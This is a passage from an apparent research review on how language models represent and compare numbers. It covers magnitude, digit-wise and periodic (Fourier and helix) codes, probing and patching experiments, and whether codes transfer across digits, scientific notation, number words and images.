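The similarity ratings predicted these choices poorly. Edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in those of Llama 3.1 70B, yet GPT-4o made almost no errors and Llama made many. GPT-4o's ratings therefore probably reflect how it interpreted the word "similar" rather than an inability to judge size.

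Units can also make it clear that a numeral stands for an amount. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, compared the vectors that 24 text-embedding models produced for measurements such as "5 meters". In two of the most downloaded models, the vector for 2.5 metres was more similar to the one for 7.5 metres than to the one for 3 metres. On average, the vectors correctly showed which of two measurements was closer to a third 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In most of the models, similarity between vectors followed shared characters more closely than numerical distance.

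Developers train embedding models to capture the general similarity of texts, so it may be reasonable for "2.5 meters" and "7.5 meters" to have similar vectors. To allow for this, Opitz and Michail trained linear probes to extract information about distance in size from the vectors. On measurements not used in training, the probes raised average accuracy only from 66.9% to 68.4%. The vectors may contain more information than a linear probe can extract, but the low scores aren't just a result of giving shared characters too much weight.

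### The gap between 99 and 100

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for effects of the digits in sentences that don't ask for a comparison, such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". People often distinguish two speech sounds more easily when the sounds fall on opposite sides of a category boundary, an effect called categorical perception. Cacioli tested whether the change from one digit to two, or from two to three, creates a similar boundary in language models.

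The study covered five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families, and the base version of the Llama model. For each number, Cacioli averaged the hidden states from four sentences, and he measured the distance between the averages for every pair of numbers. He compared these distances with two predictions. One was the logarithmic distance between the numbers, and the other added a fixed amount to it when the numbers were on opposite sides of the boundary.

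The table shows how much the added amount improved the rank correlation between predicted and measured distances. Each range spans the six models, with each model's improvement averaged over roughly the second half of its layers.

| Items | Boundary | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 4 to 20 | 10 | +0.02 to +0.09 |
| Numbers from 70 to 130 | 100 | +0.16 to +0.48 |
| Numbers from 11 to 19 | 15, as a control | Negative in all models |
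| Numbers from 130 to 170 | 150, as a control | +0.01 to +0.04 |
| Temperatures from −20 to 100°C | 22°C, between cold and hot | −0.07 to −0.01 |
| Made-up words in a stated order | Same position as 10 | 0.00 to +0.02 |

The hidden states for 9 and 10 were also 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers. At 15, the ratio was close to 1.

This gap can occur without a change in the number of tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for each of these numbers, but it had the second-largest improvement at 100. The cause could be the number of characters, as Cacioli suggests, or how people use the numbers. Writers often spell out numbers below ten, for example, so the digit 9 may appear in different contexts from 10. Repeating the test with number words could help distinguish these explanations, since "ninety-nine" and "one hundred" contain no digits. If the gap disappeared,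 the digits would be the likely cause.

The length of a string can also produce what looks like a number line. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found the direction along which a model's hidden states varied most and checked whether numbers lay along it in order. In Mistral 7B, the rank correlation between position and size was 0.96 for numbers, but it was also 0.89 for random letter strings of increasing length, which don't stand for quantities. Length doesn't explain the order in every model, since in Llama 2 7B the correlation was 0.97 for numbers and 0.45 for letters.

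Over a wide range of numbers, size affects models' hidden states more than digit count does. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), which used numbers from 1 to 1,000, logarithmic size accounted for 55 to 63% of the variation in distances between hidden states, and digit count for 8 to 15%. The gap at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, stands out between 70 and 130 because these numbers are so close in ratio. Digit count affects people too. *Perceiving the "Smallest" or "Largest" Multidigit Number* (2025) concludes that a number's scale is crucial to how people judge its size.

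In his study of boundaries, Cacioli also asked the models which of two numbers was larger. The Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen instruction-tuned models were at least 99.9% accurate, and digit count affected only their confidence. Among pairs with the same ratio, they were more confident when the two numbers had different digit counts. In Llama, the average gap between the scores of the two possible answers was 8.39 for these pairs and 7.77 for pairs with matching digit counts. The question is about size, so the effect can't come from the ambiguity of the word "similar".

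Cacioli then changed Llama's hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence about 70 times as much as a change in a random direction. At layer 16, where the gap between the two groups was clearer, the effect was about 3% as large as at layer 5. This suggests the model uses the information in its early layers. However, every two-digit number is larger than every one-digit number, so the change may have altered the model's information about size as well as digit count.

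### Distance, size and ratio effects

Besides the distance effect, people show a size effect. They find 1 and 2 easier to compare than 8 and 9, although both pairs differ by 1. The two effects combine in a ratio effect, in which comparison becomes easier as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one rises. Researchers studying models use accuracy, confidence or the similarity of internal vectors instead of reaction times.

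Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Human Behavioral Benchmarking*, reported all three effects in models' embeddings. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, extended the test to hidden states in four models, using the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic and counting. The distance and ratio effects were strong in all these contexts.

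Edit distance can't explain these results, because any single digit is one replacement away from any other. But the results don't establish an abstract code for quantity either, because much of the order among numerals can come from the contexts they appear in, as Anceresi and colleagues' fastText vectors showed.

Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematical text, showed the size effect in sentences about a larger number or the next number, but not in sentences about a smaller number or the previous one. BERT, a much older model, showed it in all four kinds of sentence. Hu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Math gives more weight to the logic of each task than to general size.

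The effects are harder to find in models' answers because simple comparisons are too easy. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when GPT-3 was asked directly which of two numbers was larger, it was too certain for any distance effect to appear. When it compared the sizes of animals, its confidence generally rose with the difference in size.

In the study of Weber's law, Cacioli made the numerical comparisons harder by mixing ways of writing numbers, as in "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama 3's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times as large. Qwen2.5 also showed a ratio effect, but Mistral's answers depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. When both numbers were in digits, Llama was 99.9% accurate, which was too high for a ratio effect to show.

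Mistral scored only 50% with digits because it kept choosing the answer in the same position. The same version was at least 99.9% accurate in Cacioli's other study, so the low score probably comes from the prompt or the scoring rather than an inability to compare numbers.

A distance effect also appeared when GPT-4.1 compared numbers in scientific notation with numbers in ordinary digits. Yuchi and colleagues found that it made errors at all ratios, but especially when the numbers were close. This could mean that the model compares approximate sizes. It could also come from reading errors, since misreading a number by a few per cent would change the answer only when the other number was close.

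### Models that reason before answering

Marjieh and colleagues left reasoning models to future work, and no one appears to have repeated their tests on such models. Li and colleagues' 12 models all answered without a separate reasoning stage. Yuchi and colleagues tested two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. These two models scored 58% and 64% on comparisons in mixed notation, but the example in the prompt gave only an answer, so the scores don't show what the models could do with written reasoning.

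Reasoning should help with the test-tube problems, which take only two subtractions. For the first example, a model could write 785 − 685 = 100 and 791 − 785 = 6, then choose the smaller difference. This would keep the digits from misleading it, as long as each written step treated the numerals as quantities.

The mistake can also appear in a model's written steps. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied why Llama 3.1 8B answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, an error that depends on how the prompt is laid out. The question "Which is bigger?" is slightly ambiguous, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8. An example in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by asking which *number* is larger. Reasoning step by step, Qwen2.5 7B correctly compared the whole-number parts, then argued that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

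## What form do numbers take inside a model?

Both the size of a number and its digits can affect a model's answers, but the answers alone aren't enough to determine how the model stores either. Researchers who study hidden states have proposed three kinds of code. A magnitude code represents a number's size as a position along one direction. A digit-wise code stores each decimal digit separately. A periodic code has features that repeat at fixed intervals, such as every 2 or every 10 numbers.

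### A line for size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for a magnitude code in two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. They gave the models 9,000 addition problems, with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear probes on the hidden state at each number's last digit. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of the number x:

log₂ x ≈ w · h + b

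Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

The probes' predictions correlated closely with the true logarithms in every layer, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number. Probes that could detect more complicated patterns did no better. In the first layer of the smaller Llama 2 model, the predictions mostly reflected how many digits a number had, but by layer 10 they were close to the true values. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate.

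The word "linearly" in the paper's title describes the probe, which predicts the logarithms of numbers. Its success is therefore not evidence that the model spaces numbers evenly, although Cacioli presents the paper as such evidence, in conflict with the compressed number line that AlQuabeh and colleagues found. His own measurements clearly support compression. In the Llama 3 layers with the best fit, distances between hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distance, and 0.51 to 0.69 with the plain difference between the numbers.

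Compression may come from the training text. Cacioli found that larger whole numbers appear less often in 500,000 web documents, with the frequency of a number n roughly proportional to 1/n^0.77. A code with limited room can convey more information by spreading out the common small numbers and squeezing the rare large ones together.

A logarithmic line is useful for comparing numbers but not for adding them, because adding the positions of two numbers gives the position of their product. For example, log₂ 580 + log₂ 20 = log₂ 11,600.

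In one of two causal tests on Mistral 7B with four-digit sums, Zhu and colleagues shifted the hidden states along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19 while the model wrote its answer. The answer became larger in 73% of cases, and in one example it rose from 6,455 to 12,515. Because any larger answer counted as a success, the test shows that the direction influences the size of the answer, but not that it specifies a particular number.

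The other test used activation patching. Mistral 7B has a separate token for each digit, and at each digit a probe can recover the number formed by the digits so far, such as 56 at the second digit of 5678 and 567 at the third. The researchers ran the model on 5678 + 1234 and, at layer 8, replaced the hidden states at some of the digits with those from a run on 9999 + 1234.

| Digits of 5678 replaced | Answer | Matching sum |
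|---|---|---|
| None | 6,912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| First | 10,912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| Second | 7,212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| Third | 6,932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| Fourth | 6,913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| All four | 11,233 | 9999 + 1234 |

A probe can recover the whole of 9999 from the state that Zhu and colleagues copied into the fourth position. If the addition had used that quantity, the answer would have been 11,233, but only the last digit of the answer changed, so the addition apparently did not use it. The result was less clear in early layers, where replacing the last digit's state had a larger effect than the researchers expected.

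Models may use a magnitude code to compare numbers. Cacioli found that shifting hidden states in early layers along a direction for size affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as shifting them in random directions. In later layers, where distances between hidden states followed size most closely, the ratio was only 1.2.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833. If a model stored this result as a slightly imprecise position on a number line, its wrong answers should be close to 833, such as 831 or 834. Answers such as 823 and 633 are further away, but each has only one wrong digit.

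When Llama 3 8B was given 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o's errors were also mostly multiples of 10 when it added 15 numbers.

Llama also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It chose the wrong number in 8% of pairs when the hundreds digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 6% when the units digit differed. If Llama used a magnitude code, it should have made the fewest errors on pairs that differed in the hundreds, because those numbers are furthest apart.

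Levy and Geva propose that the model stores each digit d as a point on its own circle:

circle(d) = (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

The digits 0 to 9 are arranged in a circle, each a tenth of a turn from the next, so 9 is next to 0. A three-digit number has three such circles, one for each digit.

The table below compares 199, 200 and 299 to show how different this is from a magnitude code. The last column gives the straight-line distance between two numbers if all three circles have a radius of 1.

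| Pair | Gap in log₂ | Digits that differ | Distance in the digit-wise code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 0.007 | 3 | 1.07 |
| 200 and 299 | 0.580 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 199 and 299 | 0.587 | 1 | 0.62 |

In the magnitude code, 199 and 200 are almost the same, and 299 is far from both. In the digit-wise code, 199 and 299 are the closest pair because only the hundreds digit differs, and 199 and 200 are the furthest apart because all three digits differ.

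To test for the circles, Levy and Geva trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over layers 3 onward, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that instead treated the whole number as one of 2,000 positions on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time.

That last comparison puts the magnitude code at a disadvantage, because a digit probe only has to be accurate to a twentieth of a turn, while a probe with 2,000 positions has to be accurate to one part in 4,000. Probes for the number's digits in other bases are a fairer control. Base 7 digits, for example, need even less precision than base 10 digits, but accuracy in other bases was usually no more than 20%, though somewhat higher in base 5.

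In the causal test, the researchers reversed the hidden state's position on one circle to change a digit by 5. Reversing the tens digit in "375 + 0 =", for example, should make Llama answer 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. When the researchers instead tried to produce a specific number by moving the state along a line that represents size, they succeeded less than 1% of the time.

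The circles therefore influence the answer, but the intervention failed to produce the intended number in at least 85% of cases. The researchers also had to make the reversed component 19 times as strong. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also store the number in other ways, or that some information may have moved to other positions before layer 3.

### Waves that single out one answer

Errors that are multiples of ten could also come from a model that doesn't encode each digit separately. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it answered 99.7% correctly. They measured how each part of the model changed the scores of possible answers. For 15 + 93, some parts raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised those of all even numbers or all numbers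 ending in 8.

A Fourier transform describes such patterns as a sum of waves. A wave with a period of 10 rises and falls once every ten numbers, so it can favour every number with a particular last digit. The strongest short-period waves in GPT-2 XL had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Waves with much longer periods favoured answers of roughly the right size.

The waves can identify the answer together even if none does so alone, as can neurons that each favour a range or a digit pattern. If the long waves favour numbers from 104 to 112, a short wave that favours a last digit of 8 is enough to select 108. The long waves' estimate of size can be off by up to 4 without changing the answer.

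Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing long or short waves from the outputs of the model's attention layers, its MLPs or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From both | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The model's errors also fit this explanation. Without long waves in the MLPs, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

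The model seems to depend on periodic features that it learned from ordinary text. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% accuracy when trained on addition alone. It reached 100% in all five attempts when the researchers gave it fixed number embeddings from a model already trained on text.

### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a line for size with circles for the repeating features. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Their formula for the hidden state at a number a is

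h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The brackets contain nine values: the number itself and two coordinates for each of the four circles. The matrix C, which the researchers fit to the data, maps these values into the hidden state. With a single circle, the result would be an ordinary helix, shaped like a spiral staircase.

This code differs from the digit-wise code mainly in how it treats the tens. On a circle for the tens digit, 40 and 49 share a point, but on the circle with a period of 100 they are at 0.40 and 0.49 of a turn. A probe may not be able to distinguish the two codes, because it could read the tens digit accurately from either circle. If it rotates the circle with a period of 100 back by 0.045 of a turn, every number is within 0.045 of a turn of its tens digit's position, which is just close enough to round to the right digit.

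To test causation, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the nine-value helix approximation instead of the real hidden state. In GPT-J, patching in the real state raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix raised it by 7.21. A standard compression to nine values that assumes no particular shape raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, and removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

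The helix did worse than the standard compression on some other tasks: multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, and solving x − a = 0. GPT-J probably uses further information about numbers in its hidden state for these tasks.

A model can add numbers on a circle by adding their turns, as in the FoNE encoding. For 15 + 93, the positions on the circle with a period of 100 are 0.15 and 0.93 of a turn, which add up to one full turn and 0.08. The answer therefore ends in 08, and the model can use the line for size to tell 108 from 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after a method that earlier researchers had found in small models.

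In GPT-J, attention copies the two helices to the final position, mainly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into scores for the possible answers. The researchers could not find the operation that combines the two angles, though it might use the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Llama probably uses other methods as well.

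A model could instead add numbers using their positions on a line, but the line would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states that explained 99.7% of the variation along it. Adding with this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Circles tolerate more noise because the model only has to distinguish a few positions on each.

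The helix may also explain the scattered errors without any separate digits. Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more likely than other errors to involve a carry, which suggests that missed carries were not the cause. The scores of possible answers rose and fell with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also had high scores. Levy and Geva's finding is therefore good evidence against addition on a plain line, but weaker evidence for a separate circle for each digit.

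Magnitude and periodic features can exist in the same hidden state. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods are generally larger, so the distance between two hidden states mostly reflects the numbers' magnitudes, even if the smaller circles determine the last digit. This could reconcile the evidence for circles with Cacioli's finding that logarithmic magnitude dominates the distances. He planned to test for periodic features only if simpler models of the distances fitted badly, and he never ran the test because they fitted well.

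### The same waves in other models

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of numbers in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The same 63 frequencies were strongest in all eight. Other tokens that the models shared did not show this agreement.

They also designed a probe that consists entirely of waves. It first converts the hidden state into a shorter list of values z, and then scores each number n from 0 to 999:

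score(n) = Σ zₖ aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖn)

The sum runs over all the values in z. Training sets the height aₖ, starting point φₖ and frequency fₖ of each wave. The probe's answer is the number with the highest score.

Štefánik and colleagues tested six models on numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal documents and mathematical problems. In most cases, their probes identified numbers they had not seen in training with over 90% accuracy. A probe trained on one layer of the smallest Llama model also worked on most of its other layers, apart from the first and last. The researchers attribute this mainly to each layer adding its output to a running total, which preserves how numbers are represented from layer to layer.

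The probe did worse on long numerals. At a numeral's last token, it recovered the token just before it with 99% accuracy. But for numerals of more than three tokens (numbers of at least a billion), accuracy on the earlier tokens dropped quickly and was close to zero for the fifth token back. The model may never hold all of such a number in a single hidden state. It could still calculate with the number by attending to the earlier tokens directly, but it would be working with separate pieces.

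When three of the models were about to give a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues also used the probe to construct a hidden state for the right answer and blended it into the model's own state. At the best layer and strength, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The method can't correct unknown errors because it requires knowing the right answer in advance, but the results show that the later layers can use a number in this form. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and were trained mainly on English text.

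### A peak at ten may mean very little

Periodic features are so easy to find that their presence may not be very informative. *Convergent Evolution* reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model it examined, and in older word vectors such as fastText. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

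A peak therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful about arithmetic. A stricter test is whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder after division by the period. For a period of 10, that remainder is the number's last digit.

The paper proves a theorem relating the two. The theorem applies to the embeddings of the N numbers from 0 to N − 1 and a period T that divides N. Φ_T is the total strength of the waves in these embeddings that repeat every T numbers, including shorter waves that fit a whole number of times into T.

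- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can read the remainder better than chance.
- For any T of at least 2, any strength C and any small number ε above 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C from which no linear probe can read the remainder with accuracy above 1/T + ε.

A periodic signal is necessary, but even a strong one is not sufficient. This is because, when numbers are grouped by remainder, Φ_T measures how far apart the group averages are but not how widely the members of each group are scattered.

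Number representations can have a Fourier peak at period 10 even when a linear probe can barely read the last digit from them. Suppose a model places numbers on a line and leaves a gap after every ten, so that 0 to 9 are at positions 0 to 9, 10 to 19 are at 20 to 29, and 20 to 29 are at 40 to 49. The gaps create a peak at period 10. But numbers with the same last digit are spread along the line (those ending in 8 are at 8, 28, 48 and so on), and a linear probe for the last digit can only cut the line into ten stretches, one per digit. With 1,000 numbers, it can classify at most 10.9% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Multiplying every position by a large constant can make the peak arbitrarily strong without improving the probe's accuracy.

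The first part of the theorem needs a qualification, because groups with the same average can still be partly separable. If the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at −3, 1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 are at −2, −1 and 3, both groups average 0, but a cut at 0 still puts four of the six numbers on the correct side. The claim holds for logistic regression, the type of linear probe used in the paper, because its best fit does no better than guessing when all the averages are equal.

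Trained models also show the gap between peaks and readable remainders. *Convergent Evolution* compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, after training both on the same web text. It also includes Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that updates a running memory. The scores below are adjusted so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Network | Remainder after dividing by 2 | Remainder after dividing by 10 |
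|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | About 0 | About 0 |
| LSTM with a running total across layers | 85 | 39 |

The LSTM had a stronger period-10 signal than the transformer, but the numbers within each group were too scattered for the probe to use it. Adding each layer's output to a running total, as transformers do, made much of the information readable.

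When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping each number's overall frequency, the transformer's peaks remained but its probe scores fell to zero. Swapping numbers between documents reduced the score for remainders after division by 10 from 85 to 29. Frequencies alone were enough to produce the peaks, but the transformer evidently learned the remainders from the words and other numbers around each numeral.

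### How the tokenizer shapes the code

Models that learn only addition, without any ordinary text, can acquire the same features in another way. *Convergent Evolution* trained transformers on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. To produce each token of the answer, such a model has to calculate

answer token = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1000,

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after dividing by 1,000. That remainder also determines the remainders for 2, 5 and 10. The models developed clear peaks at these periods, and probes could read the remainders almost perfectly. Two different training algorithms led to the same result.

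When every number and sum was below 1,000, each fitted into a single token and the model never had to discard the thousands. In this setting, the model's code for numbers varied between training runs, and probes were close to chance for every period.

This result limits what one can infer from periodic features. In these models, the features arise from how the tokenizer divides numerals, and addition itself does not require them. Language models, by contrast, can also learn the features from text, as the first set of experiments showed. In several pretrained models, probes could read remainders after division by 10, 100 and 1,000 even from numerals split into two or three tokens.

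### Does base ten make it a numeral code?

A code with periods of 2, 5 and 10 is arguably just a numeral in another form. *Convergent Evolution* provides direct evidence that the periods come from the writing system. Models that learned addition in base 10 developed readable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10, while models that learned it in base 15 developed them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks were at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. Arithmetic is the same in every base, so a code that depended only on quantities should not have changed.

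Closeness in a digit-wise code also depends on the base, as edit distance does. In base 8, 199, 200 and 299 become 307, 310 and 453, so 199 differs from 299 in all three digits and is closer to 200. If a model confuses 199 with 299 because they share their last two digits in base 10, its mistake reflects how people write numbers, even if the mistake never depends on the prompt's notation.

A decimal code can still be abstract, like the power-of-ten code McCloskey proposed for people. Every whole number has exactly one sequence of decimal digits, so "five hundred and eighty" could produce the same three circles as "580". The periodic features also describe the quantity itself. The number 580 is even and divisible by 10 in any notation, although a model might not track these properties if people counted in another base.

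Some models also contain information about numbers that is hard to see in their decimal digits. Probes could read a number's remainder after division by 7 from the embeddings of DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, with an adjusted score of 84, and its remainder after division by 9 with a score of 92. Neither remainder depends only on the last few digits. Probes on most of the smaller models scored close to chance on both.

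Calendar problems provide the best evidence that a decimal code can apply beyond decimal numerals. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then to convert 14 into February. It could have used a circle with a period of 12 instead, since months repeat every 12.

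Patching supports this account in both directions. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the hidden state from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the state from the question about August into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, this second kind of patch produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never produced a month. The model could also have the right sum but give the wrong month, as with 20 months after October, where the sum is 30.

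The researchers also trained probes for periodic features on ordinary addition, and used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the features ten times as strong as normal, which suggests the model uses other information too. But the tasks shared 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, and these neurons wrote to the same periodic features in each task.

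"August" contains no decimal digits, so the code for 8 in these problems can't be a copy of the characters in the prompt. The model may have learned the connection from dates written with numerals, such as 08 for August, which would explain why the sum is in base ten. A code learned from decimal writing could therefore still be used for other inputs. Levy and Geva found a similar hint with number words. Their digit probes, trained only on numbers written in digits, correctly identified up to 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

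Numerals in another base would be a better test than English number words, which are also organised in tens. In base 7, 66 stands for the quantity 48. Researchers could tell a model which base a prompt uses, then check whether probes trained on ordinary digits recover 48 or 66 from its hidden states. If the probes recover the digits 4 and 8, and changing those features changes the model's calculation as predicted, the code is decimal but doesn't depend on the prompt's notation. If the probes recover only the two 6s, the model has stored the numeral but not yet worked out the quantity.

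## Is one code for size shared across notations, and do models use it?

Most probing studies have used only ordinary digits, so they can't show whether a code carries over to other notations. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on both ordinary digits and scientific notation, and compared the probes' readings with the models' answers.

### One probe for two notations

The researchers generated 11,200 pairs of numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, with 1,400 pairs for each length from two to nine digits. One number in each pair was in scientific notation. They asked which was larger, recorded the hidden state at each numeral's last token, and trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of the number. They scored the probes with

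R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both ordinary digits and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998. A probe trained only on ordinary digits scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and the score was 0.34 the other way around.

A high R² is easy to get when the numbers range from tens to hundreds of millions. If the numbers were spread evenly within each length, a probe that detected only the number of digits, or only the exponent, would score about 0.99. The mixed probe was more precise, with a typical error of 2.3%. But the probes trained on one notation scored far below 0.99 on the other, so they didn't reliably recover even a number's rough order of magnitude there.

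The mixed probe was also less precise outside the artificial prompts. On numerals from scientific papers, R² was 0.51 and the typical error was 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in real papers play many roles, which the model may store in different ways.

### Why the transfer result matters more

As in the toy model with separate codes, a mixed probe can succeed even if the two notations share nothing. Let s be the logarithm of a number, measured from the average, and let u and v be two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Suppose the hidden state is s u after ordinary digits and s v after scientific notation:

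- A probe trained on ordinary digits learns the weights u. It gives u · (s u) = s on ordinary digits, but u · (s v) = 0 on scientific notation.
- A probe trained on both can learn the weights u + v, and (u + v) · (s u) = (u + v) · (s v) = s.

The transfer test is therefore more informative about whether the code is shared. The mixed result still matters because a later layer could read size along u + v, as the probe does.

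Probes that detect whether a model's answer is right show a similar pattern. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained one such probe on each of seven sets of questions. The probes mostly pointed in very different directions and often failed on the other sets. A probe trained on all seven sets performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes.

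Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a formula for how well a probe transfers when it sorts examples into two groups, such as large and small numbers:

error rate ≈ Φ(−α d / 2σ)

Here α is the cosine of the angle between the directions that separate the groups in the two contexts. In the new context, d is the distance between the groups' averages and σ is the spread along the probe. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is four times σ, the error rate is about 2% when the directions match (α = 1), 16% when α = 0.5, and 50% when they are at right angles (α = 0).

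Two notations can share part of their code for size even when probes transfer poorly between them. Suppose a third of the squared length of each notation's direction comes from a common component. A probe trained on one notation would then predict s/3 for a number of size s in the other. Its errors would be 2s/3, so R² would be 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56, the same as one of the measured scores. Yet the probe would put every number in the right order, and a probe along the common component alone could read size in both notations.

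A constant offset could also lower R². If scientific notation shifted every hidden state by the same amount, the probe's predictions might all be too high but still in the right order. An offset or a wrong scale would not affect a rank correlation.

The choice of layer may also have lowered the transfer scores. Yuchi and colleagues selected the layer where each probe did best on the kind of data it was trained on, and the best layers for scientific notation were near the top of the model. A probe trained on ordinary digits may therefore have come from a layer where the size of 5.7 × 10² was not yet readable. The transfer scores are good evidence against one fully shared code, but they don't rule out a partly shared one.

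### Digits, number words and images

Studies that compare digits with English number words also suggest that the two notations partly share a code for size. Levy and Geva's probes, trained only on digits, correctly decoded many number words, though accuracy varied between layers and peaked at layer 14 of Llama 3 8B.

Hu and colleagues found that the digits 1 to 9 and the corresponding number words occupied separate regions of the hidden states but had nearly parallel layouts. This looks more like one layout shifted between notations than two layouts at right angles. In Qwen2.5-Math, the same line also separated odd from even numbers in both notations. But these comparisons used projections onto two dimensions, and they did not test whether a size probe trained on digits works on words.

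Some individual neurons also respond similarly to digits and number words. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that respond most to numbers around a preferred value, and compared each neuron's responses to digits and words, such as "17" and "seventeen". In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two sets of responses had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The correlation was about 0.7 in Llama 70B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In Qwen models, few of the most number-sensitive neurons had a preferred value of this kind.

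The study found neurons that respond to a quantity in either notation, as Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's definition of an abstract representation requires. But the responses were only partly the same, and random neurons also had fairly high correlations. The study did not test whether these neurons affect the models' answers.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) reports a causal test on Google's Gemma 4 12B, which accepts images as well as text. The model answered addition and subtraction problems that were either typed or shown as pictures of the same digits. The researchers found 22 directions along which swapping the hidden states of two prompts usually swapped the answers. They then applied the directions found with typed problems to pictured ones, and vice versa.

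| What the researchers reused | Share of the original effect |
|---|---|
| The same directions | 53.2% |
| The directions after a rotation | 71.8% |
| The directions after a rotation and a change of scale | 91.4% |
| The directions after a change of scale only | 0.6% |

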